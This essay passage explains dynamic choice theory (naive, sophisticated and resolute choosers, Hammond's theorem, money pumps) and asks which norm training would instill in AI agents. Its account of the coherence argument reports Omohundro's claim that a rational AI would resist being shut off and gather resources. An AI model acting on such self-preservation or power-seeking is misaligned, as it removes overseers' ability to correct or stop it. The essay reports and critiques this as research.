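# Which dynamic choice norm would training favor in AI agents?

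## Decision trees, plans and the kinds of chooser

Dynamic choice theory is the branch of decision theory that studies choices spread over time, where what an agent does now affects its later options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the field's central problem, which is that a series of choices can serve an agent's concerns badly even when each choice in it suits those concerns perfectly well. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules, called choice norms, for choosing at each point in such a series. Under one norm, the agent picks whatever looks best from that point on; under another, it carries out the plan it made at the start; and under a third, it forecasts its own later choices and plans around them.

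A well-known argument about AI risk depends on which norm advanced AI agents would follow. According to that argument, advanced agents will maximize expected utility, meaning they will behave as if they gave each possible outcome a number (its utility), weighted the numbers by probability, and chose the option with the highest total. The differences between the norms mostly disappear for such an agent, but if an agent values gambles in some other way, the norm it follows can determine what it ends up with and how much it pays along the way.

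### The argument from exploitation

The argument goes back to a Singularity Summit talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked what anyone could predict about a machine that understands its own behavior and can change itself to do better. John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and others had already given economists a theory of rational agents, but they derived it from axioms, and nobody can assume that a machine with a messy history obeys them. Omohundro thought it more convincing to show that breaking the axioms creates vulnerabilities, his term for anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit as the agent itself judges it. An agent that would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will keep driving around the three cities. An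 agent with the wrong attitude to bets will accept a set of them on which the bookmaker wins however the roulette wheel spins.

Omohundro then appealed to a theorem that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function for its preferences and probabilities for its beliefs. A self-improving system has an incentive to remove each vulnerability it discovers, so systems of very different designs should converge on this type. Later in the talk, he warned that even a chess program, if it were rational enough, would try to protect itself and acquire matter and energy, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being shut off. The following year, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), he described self-improving systems as driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

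Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, gave the best-known later version of this reasoning in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He put it in terms of dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are strictly worse than another available to the agent. He concluded that if a powerful machine never visibly wastes what it cares about, people should by default expect to be able to describe its behavior with probabilities and utilities, whatever goes on inside it.

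The philosopher Elliott Thornley set the argument out in order to attack it, and his version is the clearest. Slightly reworded from Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, it runs:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to exploitation: it will pursue strategies that some other available strategy dominates.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not be exploitable in this way.
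3. So sufficiently advanced AI agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

People who use the argument usually add that such agents are likely to gather power and resources and to resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. Thornley rejects premise 1, and other critics doubt that exploitation exerts enough pressure to support premise 2.

The money pump is the standard device for showing that an agent is exploitable. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an academic who holds a contract for one job but prefers a second job to it, a third to the second, and the first to the third. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. Gustafsson counts a series of offers as a money pump only if the agent knows the whole series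 in advance and still pays for what it could have kept for free. The agent must know the offers because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do, and such a loss need not reveal anything wrong with their preferences.

### Trees, plans and two conditions on choice

A decision tree is a diagram of a sequence of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. At a choice node, usually drawn as a square, the agent picks the branch. At a chance node, usually a circle, a random event determines the branch, with probabilities that the agent knows. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice node it might reach. A plan and the probabilities at the chance nodes together determine a prospect, which is a list of final outcomes with the probability of each. At the start of the tree, before any chance event has happened, an agent can compare whole plans by comparing their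 prospects. Judgments made from that point are called ex ante judgments.

Most of the disagreement about dynamic choice concerns two conditions that both sound harmless.

An agent satisfies *dynamic consistency* when, at each later node, it follows the plan it preferred at the start. It violates dynamic consistency if it plans to do one thing and then does another, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between.

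*Separability* holds when choice at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from that node. Branches that chance or the agent has already closed off make no difference. Many authors call this condition "consequentialism", which is easily confused with the moral theory of the same name. Gustafsson calls it Decision-Tree Separability and assumes it through most of his book, because backward induction, the usual way of reasoning about a tree in advance, relies on it. In backward induction, the agent works out what it would choose at the last nodes, treats those choices as fixed, and works back through the tree to the first node.

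### How an agent values gambles

An agent's behavior in a decision tree depends on how it values a gamble as a whole and on its choice norm, which determines how its choices at different times fit together. Informal versions of the AI argument tend to conflate the two, which makes "maximizes expected utility" sound like a complete description of an agent, although strictly it describes only how the agent values gambles.

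Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences have an expected utility representation if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out patterns like the academic's. Continuity, roughly, rules out an option so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs the other options. Independence, the fourth axiom, causes nearly all the problems in decision trees. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same probability, doesn't change the agent's preference between them. If the agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer "X if the coin lands heads, otherwise Z" to "Y if the coin lands heads, otherwise Z".

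People often violate Independence. Yudkowsky uses an adapted version of the Allais paradox, an experiment in which most subjects prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with each option mixed with a 50% chance of nothing, so the switch violates Independence.

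He then shows how this change in preference can lose money. A device is set to A (the certain million), and a coin toss will decide whether the subject gets to play at all. Before the toss, the subject pays a penny to set the device to B, which looks better at those odds. If the toss lets the subject play, A again offers a certain million, so the subject pays another penny to switch back. The subject ends up with A, as they would have by leaving the device alone, but has spent two cents.

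Some philosophers think that preferences of this kind can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes Lara Buchak's theory, in which an outcome has the same value in every gamble, but its contribution to a gamble's value depends on what else might have happened. Besides probabilities and utilities, her theory uses a risk function, which represents how willing the agent is to trade a risk of something bad for a chance of something good. A common reply to such theories is to redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than ordinarily winning nothing, because of the regret, and including that regret in the description removes the violation. This reply preserves expected utility theory but risks making it empty, since almost any pattern of choice could be made to fit the theory in the same way.

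An agent can also violate Completeness by having a preferential gap between two options, which means it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. Unlike indifference, a gap can persist when one option is slightly improved. In the encyclopedia's article on dynamic choice, Kay has no preference between a six-day beach vacation with her children and a two-month painting course. Adding a seventh day at the beach doesn't make her prefer the vacation, as it would if she were indifferent. An agent with gaps like Kay's violates the axioms without violating Independence, and its difficulties over time differ from those of an agent that violates Independence.

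### The lock-in example

The choosers are easiest to tell apart when they all value gambles the same way and face the same tree. Take an agent that cares only about money, so that regret cannot enter through the back door. It values a chance *p* of winning $*x* million, and otherwise nothing, at

*p·x* / (3 − 2*p*),

less any fee it pays, also in millions. When *p* is 1 the denominator is 1, and the agent values sure money at face value. When *p* is below 1 the denominator is larger than 1 and the agent marks the gamble down, to half its average payout when *p* is one half and to nearly a third of it when *p* is tiny. The factor *p*/(3 − 2*p*) is a risk function of Buchak's type. The agent is cautious, and nothing about it is bizarre.

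Option A is $1 million for sure. Option B is a half chance of $3 million. Facing the two directly, the agent computes:

- A: (1 × 1) / (3 − 2) = 1
- B: (0.5 × 3) / (3 − 1) = 0.75

The agent prefers A, $1 million for certain, to B, a half chance of $3 million. Suppose a chance event now comes before the choice. With probability 2/3 the agent gets to choose between A and B, and with probability 1/3 the tree ends and it gets nothing. Before the chance event, planning to take A gives the agent a 2/3 chance of $1 million. Planning to take B gives it a 2/3 chance of a half chance of $3 million, which it multiplies out to a 1/3 chance of $3 million.

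- Plan for A: (2/3 × 1) / (3 − 4/3) = 0.667 / 1.667 = 0.400
- Plan for B: (1/3 × 3) / (3 − 2/3) = 1 / 2.333 = 0.429

So ex ante it prefers B. Mixing the same 1/3 chance of nothing into both options has reversed the agent's preference, which violates Independence. The reversal happens because A was appealing for its certainty, and A is no longer certain when a chance event comes before the choice. If *q* is the probability of reaching the choice, the plan for A is worth *q*/(3 − 2*q*) and the plan for B is worth 1.5*q*/(3 − *q*). These are equal at *q* = 3/4, so the agent plans for A when *q* is higher than that and for B when it is lower.

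Before the chance event, the agent may also pay $10,000 to lock in B, so that it receives B automatically if it reaches the choice. It pays the fee whether or not it gets that far. Locking in B is therefore worth 0.429 − 0.010 = 0.419.

A *naive chooser* starts on the plan it now likes best without asking whether it will carry it out. The best plan on the list is to keep the $10,000 and take B later, at 0.429. So it does not pay. If it reaches the choice, it sees a sure million next to a half chance of three million, and takes the million. What it really had from the start, given how it was going to behave, was the prospect worth 0.400. (Gustafsson distinguishes naive from myopic choice, in which the agent treats every choice as if it were the only one it will ever make. The naive chooser does look ahead. Its mistake is to trust its own plan.)

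A *sophisticated chooser* predicts its later choices by reasoning backward, and picks the best plan that it expects to follow. It predicts that it would take A at the choice node, so keeping the $10,000 leads to 0.400, while paying it leads to 0.419. It therefore pays, and would pay up to about $28,600.

A *resolute chooser* adopts the plan that is best ex ante and carries it out even where it would otherwise choose differently. It keeps its $10,000. If it reaches the choice, it takes B because that was the plan, even though it values B on its own at only 0.75 and A at 1. It gets the full 0.429. The philosopher Edward McClennen is the main defender of resolute choice.

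A *history-dependent chooser* also takes B without paying, because it still prefers B when it reaches the choice. The economist Mark Machina proposed in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) that an agent's preferences at a node can take account of the risks it has already run. Such an agent has already faced a 1/3 chance of nothing, and it still counts that risk when it compares A with B, so the comparison is the same as it was at the start. The resolute chooser, by contrast, is drawn to A at this point but keeps to its plan to take B.

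| Chooser | Pays $10,000? | Receives, if it reaches the choice | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | A | 0.400 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | B, locked in | 0.419 |
| Resolute | No | B | 0.429 |
| History-dependent | No | B | 0.429 |

The naive chooser does worst by its own ex ante valuation, but only the sophisticated chooser's strategy is dominated, because it leaves the agent with exactly $10,000 less than the resolute chooser in every outcome. The naive chooser sometimes ends up with more than either of them, since it has a sure $1 million when they lose the coin toss. Foresight makes the sophisticated chooser better off than the naive one ex ante, but it also leads the agent to pay for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson and others have constructed money pumps that work against agents with perfect foresight.

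The permanence of the lock also matters. Suppose that A is the default, that the agent can get B only by paying $10,000 before the chance event, and that it can pay another $10,000 at the choice node to go back. This is Yudkowsky's device with larger payments. The naive chooser pays for B at the start, pays again to return to A, and ends up with A and $20,000 less. The sophisticated chooser foresees the second payment, declines to make the first, and settles for A at 0.400. The resolute chooser pays once, keeps B and gets 0.419. How badly a norm does depends on what the environment allows the agent to commit to, so a ranking of the norms in one tree may not hold in another.

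The naive and sophisticated choosers keep separability but give up dynamic consistency. Paying for the lock does not restore dynamic consistency, because it only removes the occasion on which the agent would have deviated from the plan it liked best. The resolute and history-dependent choosers are dynamically consistent but give up separability, because a chance event that is already over affects what they do next. An agent with this valuation has to give up one of the two conditions. Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem generalizes this point by deriving Independence from the two conditions together.

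### Why expected utility maximizers do not face the problem

An *updating expected utility maximizer* conditions its probabilities on what it has observed, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility from there on. In the same tree, if its utility equals money in millions, A has a value of 1 and B has a value of 1.5 at the choice node. Ex ante, the plans have 2/3 of those values, 0.667 and 1.000, so it prefers B both times. If it is more cautious and its utility is the square root of money in millions, A has a value of 1 and B about 0.866 at the choice node. Ex ante, the values are 0.667 and 0.577, so it prefers A both times. The chance event multiplies both values by 2/3, so it can never change which is larger.

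The same holds in bigger trees. The expected utility of a plan is a weighted sum of what the plan yields on each branch, so the best plan for the whole tree consists of the best available continuation at every node the agent might reach. A naive chooser with these preferences sets out on the best plan and never finds a reason to leave it. Backward induction leads a sophisticated chooser to the same plan, and a resolute chooser never has to act against its later preferences to stick to it. None of them would pay for the lock. An observer could not tell from the agent's behavior which of the three procedures it was using.

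This holds only if the agent breaks ties the same way each time, the odds at the chance nodes don't depend on which plan it adopts (as they would if someone predicted the plan and acted on the prediction), and, most importantly, its preferences stay the same. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes a coffee break in which the agent would most like to watch one episode of a television show, would rather watch none than two, and knows that after the first episode it will for a while prefer to watch a second. Independence doesn't apply because there are no gambles, but the procedures still lead to different choices. The naive chooser watches two episodes, the sophisticated chooser watches none, and the resolute chooser watches one. As Thoma observes, skipping the first episode is a kind of precommitment, and the agent would not have had to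 give that episode up if it had been able to resist the second. So showing that an AI agent values gambles by expected utility would not quite settle its choice norm without some reason to think its goals stay the same over the period in question.

### Rational norms and trained behavior

Everything so far could be part of a debate about rationality, as most of this literature historically was. Gustafsson aims to show that rationality requires satisfying the axioms. Thornley points out that the AI argument depends on a different claim, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will in fact satisfy them. People easily slide from one claim to the other, but the evidence for them is different.

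Whether a norm is rational depends, for example, on whether it can make sense to act against one's present preferences for the sake of an earlier plan, or whether a risk that has come to nothing is still worth caring about. Thought experiments and theorems are the right tools for answering such questions, even if no agent ever faces the decision trees they use. Whether training produces agents that follow a norm is a causal question. Developers who train an agent with rewards adjust it to raise its expected return, which is the average total reward that its policy (how it acts in each situation) earns over training episodes. Whether the agent follows a norm therefore depends on what earns reward, which situations come up in training, and what the agent does in situations unlike them. Training could fail to instill the only rational norm because it never penalized agents for lacking it, or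 could instill a norm that most philosophers reject.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly argues that vulnerability to loss changes an agent only if, roughly, the agent can detect the flaw, has enough at stake to bother, wants to fix it and can alter its own preferences.

Omohundro made part of this point in 2007 with a story about a bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the reflection for hours and came back every day for a month. He argued that selection would have removed this habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but that evolution pushes animals toward rationality only in situations that actually occur. He thought self-improving machines would be different because they would consider possible situations in advance and repair themselves before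 anyone exploited them. His prediction of convergence depends heavily on that difference. An agent that gets its habits from reward during training and cannot redesign itself is closer to the bird in this respect. If its training contained no trees like the lock-in example, the argument from self-improvement gives little reason to expect any particular behavior when the agent faces one.

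## Hammond's argument for the updating expected utility maximizer

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond published the strongest argument that consistent choice over time requires expected utility. He proved that if an agent's behavior depends only on the consequences that a decision tree makes available, the agent must have complete and transitive preferences that satisfy Independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed all three conditions. Hammond's argument doesn't rely on anyone losing money. As Levi (2012) explains in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, Hammond hoped to end much of the controversy over these axioms by showing how much follows from a view that nearly every decision theorist already accepted, that the value of an act lies in its consequences.

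According to the abstracts in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, Hammond had been working toward this argument since the 1970s. In 1977, he considered people who choose a whole policy at the start. He showed that they can expand the policy into consistent step-by-step choices in any decision tree if and only if their choices come from a complete and transitive ranking.

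### What Hammond assumes

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the argument in a simpler form. It concerns a rule that picks out, at every choice node, the branches that the agent may acceptably take. The rule can accept several branches at a node, but it has to accept at least one. Hammond requires four things of it:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule covers every finite tree that anyone could draw with the given consequences, including trees that no agent will ever face.
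- *Consistency.* The rule accepts the same branches at a node whether the node sits inside a larger tree or the rest of the tree from that node stands alone.
- *Consequentialism.* If two trees make the same prospects available, acceptable behavior leads to the same prospects in both.
- *Continuity.* If an option stays acceptable while the probabilities at the chance nodes approach certain values, it is still acceptable when they reach those values.

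We find the prospects a tree makes available by working backward from its end. At a choice node, the agent can get any prospect that any of the branches offers. At a chance node, it gets a mixture of one available prospect from each branch, weighted by the branch's probability. Trees with very different shapes can make the same prospects available.

Hammond calls consistency "almost tautological". An agent at a node faces only the rest of the tree, so Hammond thinks an earlier recommendation for that node has no force if it differs from what the agent would do there now. He points out in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that even a naive chooser is consistent in this sense. It departs from its plan, but at each node it does what it would do if the tree began there.

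Hammond defends consequentialism by counting anything that matters as a consequence. If an agent cares about keeping its resolutions, the description of the outcome should include whether it kept them. He admits that this can turn the principle into a tautology, and says he would rather people argued about which consequences to include, as Machina and his critics have done.

### Deriving Independence

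Gul and Lantto (1990) set out the main step with two small trees in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*. Take any prospects X, Y and Z, and a probability α between 0 and 1.

In the choose-now tree, the agent immediately chooses between a mixture that gives X with probability α and Z otherwise, and a mixture that gives Y with probability α and Z otherwise. In the choose-later tree, the chance event comes first. With probability α, the agent reaches a node where it chooses between X and Y, and otherwise it gets Z.

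1. Suppose that the agent, offered only X and Y, accepts only X.
2. The same choice between X and Y appears inside the choose-later tree. By consistency, the agent accepts only X there too.
3. So in the choose-later tree it ends up with an α chance of X and otherwise Z.
4. The choose-now tree makes the same two prospects available. By consequentialism, the agent accepts only the mixture with X in it.

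An agent that prefers X to Y must therefore prefer the mixture with X to the mixture with Y. If it accepts both X and Y, the same steps show that it accepts both mixtures. There are no other cases, because the agent must accept at least one option, so the converse also holds and an agent that prefers the mixture with X must prefer X. Since the rule covers every finite tree, this is true for any X, Y, Z and α, which is Independence.

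The probability α must be above zero. If α were zero, both mixtures would be Z, so Independence would require the agent to be indifferent between any X and Y. Hammond therefore excludes zero-probability branches from his trees.

The agent in the lock-in example shows how the premises conflict with other ways of valuing gambles. Let X be $1 million for sure, Y a half chance of $3 million, Z nothing, and α 2/3. Offered X and Y alone, the agent takes the sure million. Offered the two mixtures, it takes the 1/3 chance of $3 million, which it values at 0.429, over the 2/3 chance of $1 million, which it values at 0.400. It therefore has to violate one of the premises in the choose-later tree. The naive and sophisticated choosers take the million there, which violates consequentialism because they end up with different prospects in two trees that offer the same options. The resolute and history-dependent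 choosers take the half chance of $3 million, which violates consistency because they would turn it down if the choice stood alone.

A similar tree rules out circular preferences like the academic's. If the academic is offered all three jobs at once, at least one must be acceptable, say job 1. The same decision can be split into two steps, where the academic first either takes job 3 or goes on to a choice between jobs 1 and 2. The same jobs are available, so job 1 must still be acceptable, and the academic can only get it at the second step. Consistency then requires the academic to accept job 1 when offered only jobs 1 and 2, but the academic prefers job 2. Starting with job 2 or job 3 leads to the same contradiction.

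### From Independence to expected utility

None of this uses continuity. Hammond notes that the other three premises imply only a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Independence. An agent with such a ranking may not maximize expected utility. For example, an agent might always minimize its risk of death, and consider its chance of a prize only when two options carry exactly the same risk. Its ranking satisfies Independence, but no utility function represents it, because any finite utility for death would make some small risk worth taking for the prize.

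Continuity rules out sudden jumps in an agent's choices. Suppose an agent can choose between a 10% risk of death with no prize and a slightly higher risk with a prize if it survives. Its choices violate continuity if it accepts only the first option however small the extra risk is, but only the second when the extra risk is exactly zero. Without jumps like this, the agent must maximize expected utility, and its behavior determines its utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit.

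The argument so far covers trees in which the agent knows all the probabilities. It also needs state-independence when the agent has to supply its own probabilities, as it would for a horse race. Hammond (2022) treats this case in detail in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. Here the premises also imply a version of the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of Independence for events without given probabilities. With continuity added, each combination of a state of the world and a consequence has a number, and the agent maximizes a sum of these numbers.

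But the sum doesn't separate beliefs from values. If a prize counts for twice as much in the sum when it rains as when it's dry, the agent may think rain is twice as likely, or it may care twice as much about the prize in the rain. State-independence requires the agent to rank gambles over consequences the same way in every state, which lets Hammond use the same utilities in every state and attribute the remaining difference to probability. He also needs each state to have at least three consequences that the agent ranks strictly. When the agent learns that some states are impossible, it divides the probability of each remaining state by the total probability of the remaining states. This is Bayes' rule, so the theorem yields an *updating* expected utility maximizer.

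### Two meanings of "consequentialism"

Later economists divided Hammond's premises differently and gave his terms different meanings. In *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, Karni and Schmeidler (1991) proved a result that many people now cite in place of Hammond's. According to Sarin and Wakker's *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (1994), the result is that an agent can satisfy dynamic consistency, separability and the reduction of compound lotteries together only if it maximizes expected utility. An agent reduces compound lotteries when it treats a gamble over further gambles as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds.

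In this later formulation, "consequentialism" means separability. Sarin and Wakker point out that Hammond called separability "consistency" and used "consequentialism" for the other conditions.

| What the agent does | Hammond's term | Later term |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at a node by what it can still reach | Consistency | Separability, or "consequentialism" |
| Carries out the plan it preferred at the start | Part of consequentialism | Dynamic consistency |
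| Values a gamble over gambles by its overall odds | Part of consequentialism | Reduction of compound lotteries |

The terms still cause confusion. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, summarizes the 1988 theorems, and Hammond himself praised the summary. It labels one premise "dynamic consistency" and explains it as the requirement that behavior at a node not depend on how the agent got there, which later writers call separability.

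McClennen separated the conditions because, as he argued in his chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), Hammond's single principle, as Hammond used it, imposed several distinct requirements. Separating them lets someone reject separability and keep the others, as McClennen did. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) confirms that McClennen's separability condition and Hammond's consistency are equivalent for a dynamically consistent agent.

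### Folding back the tree

The later formulation also makes a third escape visible: the agent can stop reducing compound lotteries. Suppose the agent in the lock-in example *folds back* the tree, replacing each later gamble with the sure sum it considers equally good. At the choice node, A is worth $1 million and B is worth $750,000. From the start, a 2/3 chance of $1 million is worth 0.400, and a 2/3 chance of $750,000 is worth

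(2/3 × 0.75) / (3 − 4/3) = 0.300.

The agent therefore plans to take A and does so. It satisfies both dynamic consistency and separability. But it values a 2/3 chance of getting a 1/2 chance of $3 million at 0.300, and a 1/3 chance of $3 million at 0.429, although the overall odds are the same. It would pay up to about $28,600 to swap the whole tree for a single random draw with a 1/3 chance of $3 million.

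People may behave somewhat like this. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, cites evidence that they don't always reduce compound lotteries but seem to replace the later gambles with sure sums they value equally.

Sarin and Wakker think this escape has greater drawbacks than it appears to. Their example is an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw a tree that resolves the weather first, the crowd first, or both at once, and the vendor makes no decision in between. If the vendor folds back the weather-first tree, they can evaluate the profits on warm days without looking at the cold days. Folding back the crowd-first tree likewise lets them evaluate the profits with a big crowd without looking at those with a small one. Using a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman,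 Sarin and Wakker show that if all three trees must give the same preferences, the vendor can evaluate every event separately from the others, which is Independence for this setting.

Their proof doesn't multiply probabilities or even assume that the vendor has any. An agent that folds back and violates Independence must therefore care about the order in which it learns two facts, even when it can't act between learning one and learning the other. Sarin and Wakker accept that the order might affect people in a psychology experiment, but they see no reason for it to matter in decision analysis. This seems right for an agent that cares only about final outcomes, and it makes giving up reduction the least attractive of the three escapes.

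Weaker versions of folding back don't lead to Independence. Gul and Lantto consider a commuter with two equally good plans: drive if it rains and bike if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. They require the plan "drive if it rains, walk if it is sunny" to be just as good. They prove that, for a dynamically consistent agent whose preferences are continuous and favor better odds, this requirement is equivalent to *betweenness*, which means that an agent indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

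Betweenness permits the reversal in the lock-in example. That agent's valuation covers only gambles with a single prize, but one can extend it to other gambles and satisfy betweenness by valuing each gamble at the sum for which three times the average shortfall below that sum equals the average excess above it. So an agent can solve each part of a tree separately in the commuter's sense and still plan for B while preferring A on its own. To derive Independence, Hammond needs the stronger requirement that the agent's choice at a node ignore the rest of the tree.

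### Predictable regret

Hammond's 2022 paper gives the argument a new motivation. It starts with pairwise comparisons of prospects, which determine whether choosing one over the other would be regrettable. Preferences are *prerational* if some rule for behaving in every finite tree never leads to a regrettable prospect, judged against what is available at the start and at each later node. Hammond proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy Independence and the sure-thing principle.

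Hammond uses "regret" to mean a mistake that the agent could have foreseen, not disappointment at bad luck. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man about to buy a car for $2,134.56 considers adding a radio for another $93.85, which seems trifling next to the price of the car. Then he realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

The lock-in agent's preferences are not prerational. If it takes A at the choice node, it ends up with a prospect that was regrettable from the start, and if it takes B, it chooses the regrettable option at the node. The new definition requires only that a suitable rule exist. It doesn't presume that the agent follows the rule or is even rational. Hammond allows the agent's plans to change as it moves through the tree, and considers these changes irrelevant because only its actual moves have consequences.

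This makes the premises more appealing but doesn't support them independently. A resolute chooser can reply that taking B is no mistake, because B was part of the best plan available. The definition rules out this reply only by assuming separability, since it compares the choice at the node only with what the agent can still reach.

Hammond contrasts his approach with that of the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who would call behavior irrational only if the person would want to change it after seeing it analyzed. By Gilboa's test, someone who studies the Allais paradox and stands by the usual choices can be rational.

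### Where the argument stops

Completeness is almost built into Hammond's framework. His rule has to accept at least one option from every pair, and if it accepts both, the theorem counts them as equally good. But Kay, who has a preferential gap between her beach vacation and painting course, might accept both too. Grilo concedes in the discussion below his summary that the theorem therefore cannot distinguish indifference from a gap. Hammond's 2022 defense is that an agent can't abstain from deciding, since doing nothing is itself an option. That is true, but it shows only that Kay will do something, not that she has no preferential gap.

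With more options, a gap in Kay's preferences can show up in her behavior. If her rule allows either option whenever she has no preference between them, it allows either the painting course or the beach vacation, whether the vacation lasts six days or seven. But when she chooses between six days at the beach and seven, it allows only seven. This violates transitivity, and so one of Hammond's premises. She could avoid this by always choosing the painting course and otherwise acting like an expected utility maximizer who preferred it. Her behavior would then satisfy every premise, even though she still had no preference between painting and the beach. The theorem therefore limits how an agent with gaps can behave, but it doesn't show that an agent who satisfies the premises has no gaps.

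Planning ahead doesn't require a complete ranking either. Huntley and Troffaes consider an agent that rejects a plan only when another does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. This agent leaves many pairs of plans unranked and violates Hammond's consistency condition, but they show that it can still find all its acceptable plans by backward induction, working back from the end of the tree.

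The unrestricted domain also matters, though less than it may seem. Hammond needs a rule for every finite tree to prove the full theorem, but two small trees are enough to expose any particular violation of Independence. It is harder to assume that a trained agent treats those two trees alike. The theorem does not rule out an agent that behaves like an expected utility maximizer in every tree it meets during training and differently in others.

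Finally, the theorem is about how an observer can represent behavior. Anthony DiGiovanni, replying to Grilo, objected that the theorem leaves open whether an agent should have complete preferences while it is still deciding what to do. An agent could satisfy all the premises by following habits or simple rules, without calculating a probability or a utility. This weakens any inference that an agent representable as maximizing expected utility contains an explicit utility function or uses one to choose. Thornley's version of the AI argument is unaffected, because it concludes only that advanced agents will be *representable* in this way.

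## Sophisticated planners and the money pumps that survive foresight

An agent that violates Independence may later want to do something other than what it now prefers. A sophisticated chooser accepts this. It controls only its present choice, and its later choices will depend on its preferences at the time, so it predicts those choices as it would predict another agent's behavior.

The economist Robert Strotz introduced this approach in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. He called it consistent planning and described it as choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". An agent can find that plan by backward induction. In Strotz's version, an agent that will be indifferent between two later options expects to take the one it prefers at the step before.

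Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and many later economists modeled consistent planning as a game between successive selves. Marciano Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, objected that this doesn't explain what it means for a single agent to plan consistently. He instead studied preferences between whole decision trees. Suppose an agent would like to commit itself to option *b* at a later node, yet is indifferent between a tree that offers both *a* and *b* there and a tree that offers only *a*. It must expect to choose *a*. His main axiom generalizes this pattern: removing options that the agent would reject at a later node doesn't change how much it values the tree. Together with axioms about ties and about the first choice, this axiom is equivalent to consistent planning. The proof assumes neither Independence nor dynamic consistency.

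Consistent planners sometimes pay little for useful information, and sometimes even pay to avoid information. In one of Siniscalchi's examples, an agent can see a fairly reliable signal before choosing between two bets, but knows the signal will lead it to pick the bet it now thinks is wrong. If the signal has a 10% chance of being wrong in each direction, and winning is worth $100 more than losing, the agent would pay $70 for the signal if it could commit to using it properly, but only $10 if it couldn't.

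Sophisticated choice is compatible with several ways of valuing gambles. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra combined it with preferences that violate Independence. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld kept both foresight and Independence, and gave up completeness, the requirement that an agent rank all its options. Seidenfeld's reason was a 1988 result of his, which Elga and Gustafsson (2026) describe in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. He showed that agents who have complete preferences, violate Independence and reason by backward induction can fall into "sequential incoherence", which means they make a series of choices that leads to a gamble they considered worse, at the outset, than something they could have guaranteed themselves.

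### How foresight stops the three-trade pump

The academic with circular preferences shows what foresight can do. They hold job 1, but prefer job 2 to job 1, job 3 to job 2, and job 1 to job 3. In a simplified version of the dean's scheme, the dean offers to swap job 1 for job 2, then job 2 for job 3, then job 3 for job 1, and charges $20 for the last swap only. If the academic refuses any offer, the dean makes no more.

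An academic who knows all this can reason backward. They would accept the third offer, because they prefer job 1 to job 3 even at a cost of $20. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with job 1 and $20 less, which they like less than job 2, so they would refuse it. Accepting the first offer would then leave them with job 2, which they prefer to job 1, so they make that free swap and no others.

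For a while, many philosophers thought this settled the matter. McClennen wrote in 1990 that sophisticated choosers avoid the pump, and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz agreed in 1995. Then in 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works against them. As Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, explains, the exploiter only has to be persistent. Suppose that the dean always makes three offers, and repeats any offer that the academic refuses. What the academic ends up with now depends only on how many offers they accept:

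- none: job 1
- one: job 2
- two: job 3
- three: job 1, less $20

The academic prefers the result of each additional swap to the result before it, so they will accept the last offer, whatever it is. Given that, they also accept the second offer, because refusing it would only reduce the number of swaps by one. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, so they end up paying $20 for the job they started with.

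This argument relies on a questionable part of backward induction. The academic has to predict what they would do after refusing the first offer, but backward induction implies that refusing it would be a mistake. Someone who has just made one mistake might make another, or at least stop trusting themselves to choose well. If the academic predicts different behavior after a refusal, the argument no longer shows that they should accept.

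### The Upfront Money Pump

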